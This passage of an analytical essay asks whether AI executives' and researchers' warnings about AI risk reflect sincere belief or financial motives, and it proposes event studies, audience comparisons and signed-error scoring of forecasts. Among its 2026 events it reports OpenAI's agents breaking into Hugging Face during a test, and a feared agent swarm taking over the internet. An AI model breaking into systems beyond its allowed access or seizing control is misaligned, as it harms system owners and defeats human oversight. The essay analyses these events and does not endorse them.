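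MIRI's summary of the 2013 meeting gives Amodei's position on six disagreements, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science, agreed with him on five. Steinhardt later became a professor instead of running a lab as Amodei did. An investigator could trace what each of them has written about AI risk since then, as a two-person version of the before-and-after design. Two people are far too few to settle the question, but they started from unusually similar views.

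Sam Altman's early statements were much blunter. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A repost, *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, notes that this was before OpenAI existed. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports that in June 2015 Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He added that as president he might spend $100 billion on safety research. Altman already had a stake in technology by then, because he headed Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and had recently put money into a company that he said was doing AI safety research.

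The *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Elon Musk calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat". He also funded research on the danger. By August 2015, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. That December, he and Altman announced OpenAI as its co-chairs.

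Other people had worried about AI risk for longer. World Spirit Sock Puppet's *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* is by someone who has been close to the center of the AI safety community since at least 2009. David Krueger, a researcher who worked on the interviews with Field, told Canadian legislators that the concern goes back decades. He called it "demonstrably false" that talk of extinction is a public relations stunt, but allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (openparliament.ca). A person can sincerely hold a belief and still state it more strongly when that is useful.

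### What an old belief can't prove

The early statements refute the accusation that lab leaders invented the danger to sell AI. They are much weaker evidence about what those leaders think now, because people can form a belief for one reason and keep it for another. Suppose a founder put the risk at 20% in 2015, and the evidence since then would have led an impartial person to 5%. If the founder still says 20% because the company's identity now depends on the danger, the statements will be consistent but the latest one will be biased. If the evidence should instead have raised the estimate to 50%, a founder who still says 20% may be playing the danger down. AI has changed so much over the decade that an unchanged estimate needs an explanation too.

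An early warning also doesn't show that its author is unbiased about everything else. A founder can be right to fear AI and still strongly want to believe that they are the best person to build it. Alexander noticed something like this in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. The post criticized OpenAI's original plan to spread AI as widely as possible, comparing it to preventing a monopoly on a cheap doomsday weapon by sending every household the instructions. Musk and Altman were afraid of AI, but they were confident in a plan for building it that Alexander, who was also worried, considered reckless.

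Alexander now faces a similar criticism. In a recent post, he argued against telling worried lab employees to quit at once and raise the alarm, a strategy he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). He wants to preserve a fallback in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for racing ahead. In both, people who think that AI is dangerous and that they are "the good guys" conclude that they should build it before anyone worse does.

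The conclusion could be right, since some companies may be more careful than others. But one commenter on the essay about responsible employees found it worrying that so many people, at so many companies, believe their own employer would use the power better than whoever replaced it. They can't all work for the most responsible lab. Jacob Coxon described the same habit after leaving Anthropic, telling Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

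A survey that asks only for the overall probability of catastrophe would miss this kind of bias. Researchers could ask lab employees for two probabilities instead:

- the chance of a catastrophe if their own company is the first to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything
- the chance if its closest rival is

Most employees would probably trust their own company more, but they may have joined it because they already trusted it. The survey would have to begin before they joined, ideally with people who had offers from two labs. If their trust in the lab they chose grew much more than outsiders' did, though both followed the same news and the lab's safety record gave no reason for the difference, the job would be a likely cause.

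### What the people who left gave up

A lab employee risks little by saying that AI is dangerous, particularly when the boss says so too. Resigning can cost a lot of money, but the amounts vary widely, and people often repeat them without checking whether the employee lost the money.

| Person | Left | What was at risk | Was it lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | Unknown | Unknown |
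| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | A salary; any shares unknown | The salary was |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | About $2 million in vested equity | No, according to OpenAI |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Unvested equity, probably worth millions | Yes |

Hinton's departure is the best known, and the one where it is hardest to estimate how much the person gave up. He was 75 and near the end of a celebrated career, so he may have given up less than a younger researcher would have. Other researchers have quit over safety, particularly at Google, but Mills notes that they had worked there for years and had presumably received their stock already, so they gave up only future pay.

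Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a promise not to criticize OpenAI is strong evidence of sincerity, because at the time he had good reason to expect to lose most of what his family owned. *OpenAI Exodus* reported in 2024 that he had given up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign. Getahun reported that OpenAI's exit agreements did threaten people's vested equity, and that Altman said the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not canceled anyone's vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo appears to have kept his.

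Coxon gave up equity when he left Anthropic, although how much he lost is uncertain. He told Mills that he left after four months, two months before any of the equity would have vested. Someone who wanted the money could have stayed until then. Coxon said that he no longer has anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, which is true as far as his shares go. But he still owns equity in OpenAI, where he worked before, so he still has a financial interest in the industry.

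The likelihood ratio shows why such acts should count for more than statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of lab researchers who sincerely fear a catastrophe would warn about it in public, and so would 20% of those who don't fear one but enjoy the attention. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 50% probability of sincerity only to 60%. Now suppose that 5% of the sincere group would risk most of their wealth to speak freely, but only 0.1% of the others would. Taking that risk has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the same 50% probability to 98%.

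The real ratio is probably lower, because leaving also brings rewards. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and former insiders can build new careers on their warnings. Giving up money also feels like a smaller sacrifice to someone who expects the world to end before they can spend it. The sacrifice is still just as sincere, since only someone who believed in the danger would discount the money for that reason.

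However, someone can be sincere and badly wrong, like the Wall Street managers who bought houses before the 2008 crash. Whether Coxon is right depends on his reasons. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead companies to do later, and outsiders can judge that forecast.

Leaving can also create a new motive to see the danger as large, because someone who has given up a fortune over it would find it painful to discover that it was small. If leavers' estimates rise after they resign, they might be justifying their decision, or they may just feel free to say what they already thought. A confidential estimate from before the resignation would help to separate these explanations.

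### Why leavers are an unusual group

People who quit in protest are not a random sample of those who know the most. They need savings or another job, and they have to think that quitting will do some good. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied to Coxon's resignation by saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed, so two people at the same company can agree about the danger and still make different decisions about leaving.

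Employees who stay at a lab and those who quit may differ only over strategy. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works. Alexander thinks that careful people can do more good inside. A worried employee who accepts Alexander's argument gets to keep a salary and shares, and so has reason to examine it closely. But a former employee with a new career as a critic has a reason to prefer Mowshowitz's argument.

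Contracts have also hidden why some people left. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who wouldn't sign a non-disparagement agreement, so a former employee who said nothing could have been content or could have signed. William Saunders, who had worked on one of the company's safety teams, answered "no comment" when someone asked why he had resigned in February 2024. Anyone who counted such people as unworried would have underestimated the concern among those who left.

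Senior staff, too, may stay for reasons other than money. The OpenAI employee who commented on the 2025 essay guessed that very capable people who care mainly about money quit after a few years to retire or start their own companies, and that those who stay often want to achieve something great in their field or help shape the future. If that's right, studies that measure only equity would miss the strongest motive of the people who run the research.

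### People who became less worried at a cost

A fair test requires looking just as hard for sacrifices in the other direction. The clearest example would be a safety researcher who decided the danger was small, said so publicly and lost a grant or job as a result. No such case is nearly as well known as Coxon's or Kokotajlo's.

This is weak evidence that worry is the more honest position, because the financial consequences of changing one's mind depend on the direction. A lab employee who becomes alarmed may have to give up shares, while a safety researcher who stops worrying can often move to a lab for a much higher salary. Such a move would look like self-interest even if the change of mind was sincere and came first. The researcher's losses are also harder to see, since they are mostly friends, standing and a sense of purpose. A researcher who quietly switches to another subject is also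 unlikely to attract much public attention.

An investigator could find these people by listing everyone who left the main safety organizations or the labs in a given year. Each person would report their estimate of the chance of catastrophe when they were hired, when they left and now, along with what they gave up by leaving. The investigator could check the earlier estimates against old emails, applications and forum posts. Someone who gave up a secure grant after concluding that the risk was low should get the same credit for sincerity as someone who gave up equity after concluding that it was high.

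## Checking whether claims move with funding needs

People who keep the same job for years still need money more at some times than at others. A founder may be seeking investment in the spring but not in the autumn, and a charity may receive most of its donations in December. If someone's claims about AI become more favorable to their fundraising whenever they need money, while the claims of similar people do not, the need for money is a likely cause. An event study makes this comparison around a dated event, such as a share offering.

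Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI leaders' statements. The evidence consists of selected cases in which a commentator notices that an alarming essay and a share offering came a few weeks apart. These cases can't show how often the same person wrote alarming essays when no offering was near.

### How to run the study

An investigator would take these steps, and preregister all the choices before reading any statements:

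1. Choose the speakers and collect everything they said in public about AI's risks or benefits over at least two years, including interviews, posts, testimony and securities filings. Searching only for words like "extinction" would miss the months when a speaker talked mainly about curing cancer.
2. Remove names and dates, shuffle the statements, and give them to at least two coders who work separately. The coders rate each statement for danger, from 0 (none) to 4 (catastrophe is likely soon), and separately for benefit.
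3. List the dates when each speaker's need for money or political support changed, such as funding rounds, share offerings, grant deadlines and legislative votes. For a funding round, the useful date is when the company began talking to investors, which may be months before it announced the deal.
4. Choose comparison speakers who follow the same news but gain nothing from the event.
5. Fix the window, for example the 60 days before each event, and state which way the claims should move if the need for money is bending them.

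Dates are hard to hide from the coders. Anyone who reads about a swarm of AI agents attacking a website will know the statement was made after July 2026. The investigator can replace such details with "a recent incident" and later ask the coders to guess the year, to check whether the dates were hidden. A language model could rate thousands of statements cheaply, but it might recognize famous essays, and a model made by Anthropic might be biased when rating statements by Anthropic's chief executive.

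Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder's average danger rating is 2.0 in ordinary months and 3.1 in the 60 days before a share offering. The comparison speakers' average rises from 1.8 to 2.6 over the same dates. The estimated effect of the offering is

(3.1 − 2.0) − (2.6 − 1.8) = 0.3 points.

One event can't establish an effect that small. If the estimate typically varied by 0.5 points from one event to another for unrelated reasons, the investigator would need (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.3)² ≈ 22 separate events for an 80% chance of detecting it. No AI company has held that many independent funding rounds, so the study would have to combine several companies. It should also repeat the calculation for randomly chosen dates, because a result of 0.3 points would be weak evidence if it often appeared when nobody was raising money.

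Companies also choose when to raise money, often when AI is in the news, so excitement or alarm could cause the offering instead of the reverse. Dates that no speaker controls, such as a grant deadline set a year ahead or a sudden fall in the stock market, are therefore more useful. In the United States, securities law also limits how a company may promote itself around a share offering, so a chief executive who becomes less dramatic then may just be following legal advice.

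### The autumn of 2026

The dispute over AI companies' warnings in the autumn of 2026 shows why these details matter. Four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive called for slower AI development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

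He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

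| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Evidence of danger |
| August 26 | METR, which tests AI models, publishes its investigation of the break-in | Evidence of danger |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns | Public attention |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk soon agree | Claims |
| October 26 | Anthropic files publicly to list its shares | Need for investors |
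| November 5 | METR reports that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Evidence of danger |
| November 10 | Anthropic amends its filing to say that it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Claims to investors |

Amodei's essay appeared 44 days before Anthropic's public filing, so a 60-day window would include it and seem to support the critics. But that window also follows the break-in and METR's investigation, which gave lab leaders a reason to warn whether or not they were selling anything. Coxon's resignation drew attention partly because of those events. Yglesias (2026), a commentator who did not think much of the news at first, wrote in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* that the resignation became a huge national story after the Hugging Face breach. If the incidents were about as likely as the share offering to prompt an essay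 like Amodei's, its date has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and supports neither explanation.

Comparison speakers would normally solve this problem, but good ones were scarce that autumn because OpenAI had already applied to list its shares and Google owned a large stake in Anthropic. The best candidates are academics without AI equity. Coders could rate their statements from before and after July. Some prominent outsiders issued warnings in September, but they had been worried for years, and nobody has measured whether their statements became more alarming.

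Amodei's earlier statements help somewhat. In January, Amodei (2026) warned of serious risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but also told readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as writing that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* complained that political institutions were far too slow for the technology, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic was calling for binding audits of the most advanced models. By September, he wanted companies to slow down, and Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he had changed his doctrine.

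His claims were already becoming stronger before the break-in, so neither the incidents nor the public filing can explain the whole change, although Anthropic was also raising private money in the spring. An event study would have to subtract the earlier trend. If Amodei's danger rating had been rising by 0.1 points a month since January, that trend alone would account for a further rise of 0.3 between June and September.

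His claims changed little once Anthropic had filed. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but the September essay had already said that pacing did not mean halting progress. The new essay also asked for laws with speed limits, to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings were only meant to prepare investors for the offering, but it is mild because the founders kept most of their shares and still gain or lose with the price.

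Coxon's resignation may explain the date of the September essay better than the break-in or the offering. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the companies used Coxon's post to highlight their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed capital. A company can choose a convenient day to publish something its chief executive sincerely believes, so the timing is better evidence about its communications strategy than about Amodei's judgment.

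### What the companies might have wanted

Commentators who agreed that the warnings served the companies disagreed about how. One theory is that warning of danger advertises the product. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, gives the best version of this argument, though he offers it as an observation about markets, not an accusation. People who worry about AI believe that it will become transformatively powerful and that this might kill everyone. Investors care mostly about the first belief, which optimists share. Worried friends who gave Yglesias investment advice mostly told him to bet on AI, including by buying Nvidia shares.

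But if power is what attracts investors, a company can promise power without mentioning extinction. The advertising theory is true only if the warning itself also helps attract them, perhaps by making the claim of power more believable. Anthropic's filing, which played down the danger, is evidence against that.

Another theory is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that the debate had returned to existential risk while neglecting current dangers, such as military AI systems that already kill people. Coders could test this by checking whether a company talks more about extinction in the weeks after bad press about surveillance or data centers. The Hugging Face break-in is a poor example of distraction, since Amodei drew attention to it in his essay and said that similar, less severe incidents had happened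 at Anthropic.

The most common accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry takes control of the rules meant to restrain it. ProMarket traces the theory to a 1971 paper by the economist George Stigler, who thought that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. In the traditional version, they do so with bribes, political donations and the prospect of jobs for officials. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years.

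The airlines had a regulator to capture, while the AI companies were asking for rules that did not yet exist. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, therefore rejects the term "regulatory capture", but he thinks the truth is just as bad because big business created these regulations and so doesn't need to capture them. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote a post about what regulatory capture looks like, and his co-blogger Tyler Cowen agree that the standard model does not apply to the AI companies' behavior.

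The content of the proposed rules is better evidence of capture than their timing. A company that wanted to shut out newcomers would favor rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for fewer hurdles for smaller companies not working at the frontier, which is evidence against that motive. However, he also wants governments to require the other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has. This would burden Anthropic's closest rivals, but it would also be a sensible request from someone who thinks those rivals are dangerous.

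A slowdown could also benefit labs financially without excluding competitors. Dayen (2026), in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?*, argues that slowing down is in the leading labs' financial interest. Suppose two labs each spend $50 billion a year on training better models, mainly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $30 billion, each saves $20 billion and neither falls behind, but a lab that cut its spending alone might lose its customers. Amodei's call for coordination is as consistent with this financial motive as with an honest fear of racing.

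### Would such a plot make sense?

Alexander thinks that if these corporate plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". A company that publicly says its product might kill everyone gives legislators a reason to restrict it, customers a reason to avoid it and talented engineers a reason to work elsewhere. Such warnings would also have been a poor way to seek favorable rules from President Trump's administration. ABC News reports that he dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

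This is a good reason to doubt a carefully planned deception, but clever people sometimes adopt bad plans. A company might also have been thinking of the midterm elections or a later president. More importantly, the argument doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, which requires no plan. It only requires a founder who fears AI and is too ready to trust their own company with it.

*The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) describes almost exactly that. Drawing on Kevin Roose's book about the industry, Cowen argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each think the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI, so each sincerely believes it would be best for the world if his own company won. On this account, they already have plenty of money, so they want the power to achieve things before their rivals do. They worry about safety, but less than they worry about losing.

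Cowen's test is whether companies keep spending money on computing power. By September, the race to buy it was intensifying despite talk of pausing. This counts against the view that the companies were already acting on their calls to slow down. It also counts against Dayen's theory, at least until the companies reach an agreement that lets them all save money.

But computing power is an imperfect measure of intentions. Companies order chips and data centers years ahead, so spending in September partly reflected older decisions. They also use the same machines to serve customers and study safety. Daniel Kokotajlo told Mills that the labs should avoid using their vast computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. The share of computing power that each lab devotes to improving models, measured before and after September 12, would be a better indicator. ABC News also reports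 that OpenAI said it had recently paused training its most advanced models. The pause would be better evidence of sincerity than any essay if evaluators confirmed that it was long and costly.

*The Big Whine*, by the economist Baker (2026), applies a harsher test. Baker writes that a fertilizer company would stop making its product if it discovered that the product could kill millions of people, so AI executives who really feared a catastrophe would shut their companies down. Amodei's answer is that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. An insincere executive could say the same, so the answer is better evidence of sincerity if the company also states what evidence would make it stop. Outsiders could then check whether the company changes that standard as the evidence gets closer to meeting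 it.

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders mean what they say but argues that this is no reason to believe them. He says almost everyone in the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement devoted to improving reasoning. If that's right, the number of warnings should count for less, but the same applies to any group of skeptics who mostly talk to one another.

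### Comparing what different audiences hear

The audience test compares what one company told investors, legislators, recruits and the public about the same question in the same month. The claims should vary with the audience if the company is communicating strategically, but stay roughly the same if they express a belief distorted by wishful thinking. News about AI can't explain the differences, since everyone in the company had the same news.

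Investors can sue a company over false or misleading statements in the document it files to sell shares. Lawyers usually respond by listing every danger they can think of, so a filing should, if anything, overstate risks. That makes the brief treatment of existential risk that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's filing more surprising. But the law mainly protects investors from undisclosed losses, and no shareholder could sue after human extinction, so lawyers have little reason to discuss it at length. Mowshowitz is also a critic who worries about AI and did not rate the filing blind, so someone else might judge its tone differently.

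General differences in tone are therefore weak evidence. A sharper comparison uses one factual question, such as whether AI was already speeding up AI research. In September, Amodei said publicly that AI was starting to do this across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that this was the main cause of much faster progress. In its amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

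A reader of the essay would probably conclude that the acceleration had arrived, while a reader of the filing would probably conclude that it was mostly still to come. Both statements can be true, because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy has a specific definition and the essay described a general trend. Coders should compare both statements with what Anthropic told legislators and recruits on this point. If the more dramatic version consistently went to audiences that could not sue, strategic communication would be the likely reason.

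There is very little public information about what labs tell recruits. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says the other companies almost always become more interested in it. By Amodei's account, then, talk of safety helps Anthropic hire, which gives it a reason to stress both the danger and its own caution. Job interviews are private, but an investigator could ask people who received offers from two labs what each lab told them about the risk.

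To check what a company tells legislators, the investigator would need private briefings and draft bills as well as public testimony. An Anthropic spokesperson told ABC News that the company had called for regulation for several years. Even if that is accurate, its lobbyists could still have asked for weaker rules than the company called for in its essays.

### Checking a company against outside assessors

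The audience test can show that a company's statements disagree, but to find out which is right, someone independent has to see the evidence the company has. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

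The August report understated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up research, which is evidence against the claim that the company exaggerates its models' power at every opportunity. An understatement would suit a company that wants to avoid triggering its own safety rules, or one whose staff would prefer to think they still have time. It could also be an honest mistake. If progress sped up only that summer, a report written in August may have relied on outdated data. To decide between these explanations, an assessor would have to establish what the report's writers knew when they finished it.

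Amodei published his warning about drastically faster progress within weeks of that report, so the public received a cautious account of the acceleration in a technical document and a dramatic one in an essay. Different people may have written them, or opinion inside the company may have changed quickly. Either way, it is hard to argue that Anthropic always leans toward hype or always toward reassurance.

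METR has incentives in both directions, because it depends on the labs for access but its work matters more when people take AI risk seriously. It criticized the company whose cooperation it needs, so its need for access evidently did not decide the result. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check METR's judgment, just as they couldn't check Anthropic's.

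One understated report is weak evidence of a tendency to understate. Now that several labs have agreed to admit outside assessors, someone could compare a long series of company reports with the assessors' conclusions and count the errors in each direction. If nine out of ten errors went the same way, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because ten coin flips give a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The assessors should write down their own estimates before they see the company's.

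### Altman's statements and OpenAI's fundraising

A longer record helps distinguish a habit from a coincidence. Altman's record is a natural one to follow because he has spoken publicly about AI risk since before OpenAI existed, and OpenAI has raised money repeatedly.

| Date | What Altman said | OpenAI's finances |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival | OpenAI did not exist |
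| January 2023 | The worst case is "lights out for all of us" | Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment that month |
| May 2023 | The US should license the most capable models, and extinction from AI should be a global priority | Four months after Microsoft's investment |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away and should bring great prosperity | A $6.6 billion funding round closed nine days later |
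| May 2025 | A heavy-handed approval process like Europe's would be "disastrous" | Five weeks after OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion |
| September 2026 | Amodei is right to call for a slowdown | OpenAI had applied in June to list its shares |

These statements do not follow one pattern. Altman sounded gloomy in January 2023, the month of the Microsoft deal, and cheerful in September 2024, just before that year's funding round closed. The theory that warnings of danger attract investors would have predicted only the gloomy tone, and the theory that investors want reassurance would have predicted only the cheerful one.

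The political mood fits somewhat better. Worry about AI peaked in 2023, Washington had turned against regulation by 2025, and alarm returned in 2026. Altman may have been adapting to what audiences wanted to hear, or he may have been responding to the same news as everyone else. In January, Amodei complained about this kind of swing, writing that "the technology itself doesn't care about what is fashionable". Comparing Altman with speakers who are not raising money would help, because a change in fashion should affect them too.

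OpenAI raises money so often that some of Altman's statements are very likely to fall near a funding round by chance. If a company raises money every eight months, and a critic counts any statement made within 60 days before or after a round, the windows cover about half the calendar. About half of all statements would then count as "close to a funding round" even if their dates were random. The six statements in the table are also well known, and well-known remarks tend to be extreme. A proper study would include hundreds of more ordinary ones.

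Private records can show more directly whether money entered the discussion. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about the safety proposal that Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, made to the company's executives in 2017. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one person's memory of a colleague, and it concerns Brockman rather than Altman. Emails and meeting notes from such discussions would reveal whether executives adjusted their public claims to suit investors, which a timeline can only suggest.

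### Safety groups and chipmakers

The test should work on people paid to warn about AI as well as those paid to reassure. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". If safety groups inflate the danger to raise money, their statements should become more alarming before grant deadlines and in the last weeks of the year, when many people give to charity. These dates are fixed in advance and unrelated to when AI incidents happen, so safety groups are easier to test this way than companies that choose when to sell shares.

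Investigators should compare the groups' fundraising appeals with their technical papers from the same months, and with statements by researchers whose funding is secure. They should expect every charity to sound more urgent in December, so a safety group's more dramatic fundraising letters are ordinary advertising if the probability of catastrophe it gives elsewhere stays the same. If that probability rises each December and falls each January, something other than evidence is changing it.

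Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign, and that they have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are also promoting their message about AI risk to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. An event study could check whether each side's messaging increases before votes on AI bills.

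For chipmakers, useful dates include quarterly results, which companies schedule in advance, and votes on export controls. If motivated reasoning is at work, their executives should sound more reassuring when buyers or legislators seem likely to hold back. Jensen Huang's remarks in 2026 roughly fit this prediction. Dina contrasted his advice in August to "pace yourselves" with his later claim of a 0% chance of doom. Between the two remarks, several lab leaders called for a slowdown, which would threaten Nvidia's sales. Huang and the lab leaders had seen the same incidents, yet the lab leaders became more alarmed and Huang sounded less so. Evidence alone can't easily explain that difference, but two remarks by one executive are again a selected case, and Huang may have been reacting to warnings he found exaggerated.

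The stock market has since provided a cleaner event. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in the week ending November 20, which many people in the industry blamed on slowing growth in AI companies' revenue. No speaker chose that date, and the fall revealed almost nothing about whether AI is dangerous, but it gave companies a sudden reason to impress investors and safety groups a reason to worry about donors whose wealth is in AI shares. A 60-day window after the fall runs until January 19, 2027, so an investigator could still register predictions for lab leaders, chipmakers and safety groups before most of the statements are made.

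## Scoring forecasts for the direction of their errors

An error in a forecast about AI is evidence of motive only if it is in the direction that the forecaster's stake would bias it, and if people without that stake do not make the same error. People with nothing to gain also forecast badly, so a failed forecast alone does not support the common criticism that the forecaster's interests were to blame.

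The Brier score can't show this, because squaring an error removes its direction. The signed error keeps it:

signed error = probability given − outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not)

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had thought this very unlikely.

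| Group | Probability given | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.086 − 1 = −0.914 | 0.84 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.023 − 1 = −0.977 | 0.95 |

Both groups did worse than someone who said 50%, who would have scored 0.25. The signed errors show that both groups' forecasts were too low, whereas experts who wanted AI to look powerful or frightening should have forecast too high. But one surprise is weak evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who keeps saying 8.6% will see the event happen about one time in twelve.

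Over many questions, one forecaster can be less accurate than another but lean less in one direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI reaches five of ten milestones. An enthusiast gives each milestone an 80% chance. A careless guesser gives five of them 90% and the rest 10%, but only two of the milestones rated 90% happen, along with three of those rated 10%. The guesser is less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.49 against the enthusiast's 0.34. But the guesser's signed errors average zero, while the enthusiast's average +0.3, an overestimate of the kind that a stake in fast progress would produce.

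Before averaging the errors, the investigator has to reverse their sign on questions where a low probability suits the forecaster. A lab employee with shares may want to believe that the newest model is safe, and so overestimate the probability that it is safe and underestimate the probability that it will cause a serious incident. Without the reversal, those two errors would cancel out.

When two groups answer the same questions, the difference between their signed errors equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcomes cancel. Researchers still need the outcomes to tell which group's forecasts were skewed. Suppose lab employees give a set of milestones an average chance of 60% and academics give 40%. If 60% of the milestones happen, the employees were probably better informed. If 40% happen, the employees erred in the direction of their interest. If half happen, the employees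 were ten points too high and the academics ten points too low, as we would expect if the groups had opposing motives.

### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The institute has scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned AI results that surprised almost everyone. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
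|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Averaging only over events that happened will always make forecasts look too low, so an average error of zero is the wrong benchmark here. Each question was about a score or a date. If these figures are the probabilities people gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, at least as soon as it did, an unbiased forecaster's probabilities would average about 50% over many such questions. Both groups averaged well below 50%, and the superforecasters' average was lower.

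The worried experts expected too little AI progress, which weakens the claim that they exaggerate it to make their field seem urgent. The superforecasters' errors do tend to fit their own interest, since their reliance on base rates is less valuable when change is fast. But that interest should have made them underestimate change in other fields too, and they overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

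Domain experts were even further off on climate technology, with forecasts of $3.50 and 0.60 million tons. They expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. People may overrate progress in their own field because they want it to succeed, but people who are already enthusiastic about a field may also be more likely to enter it.

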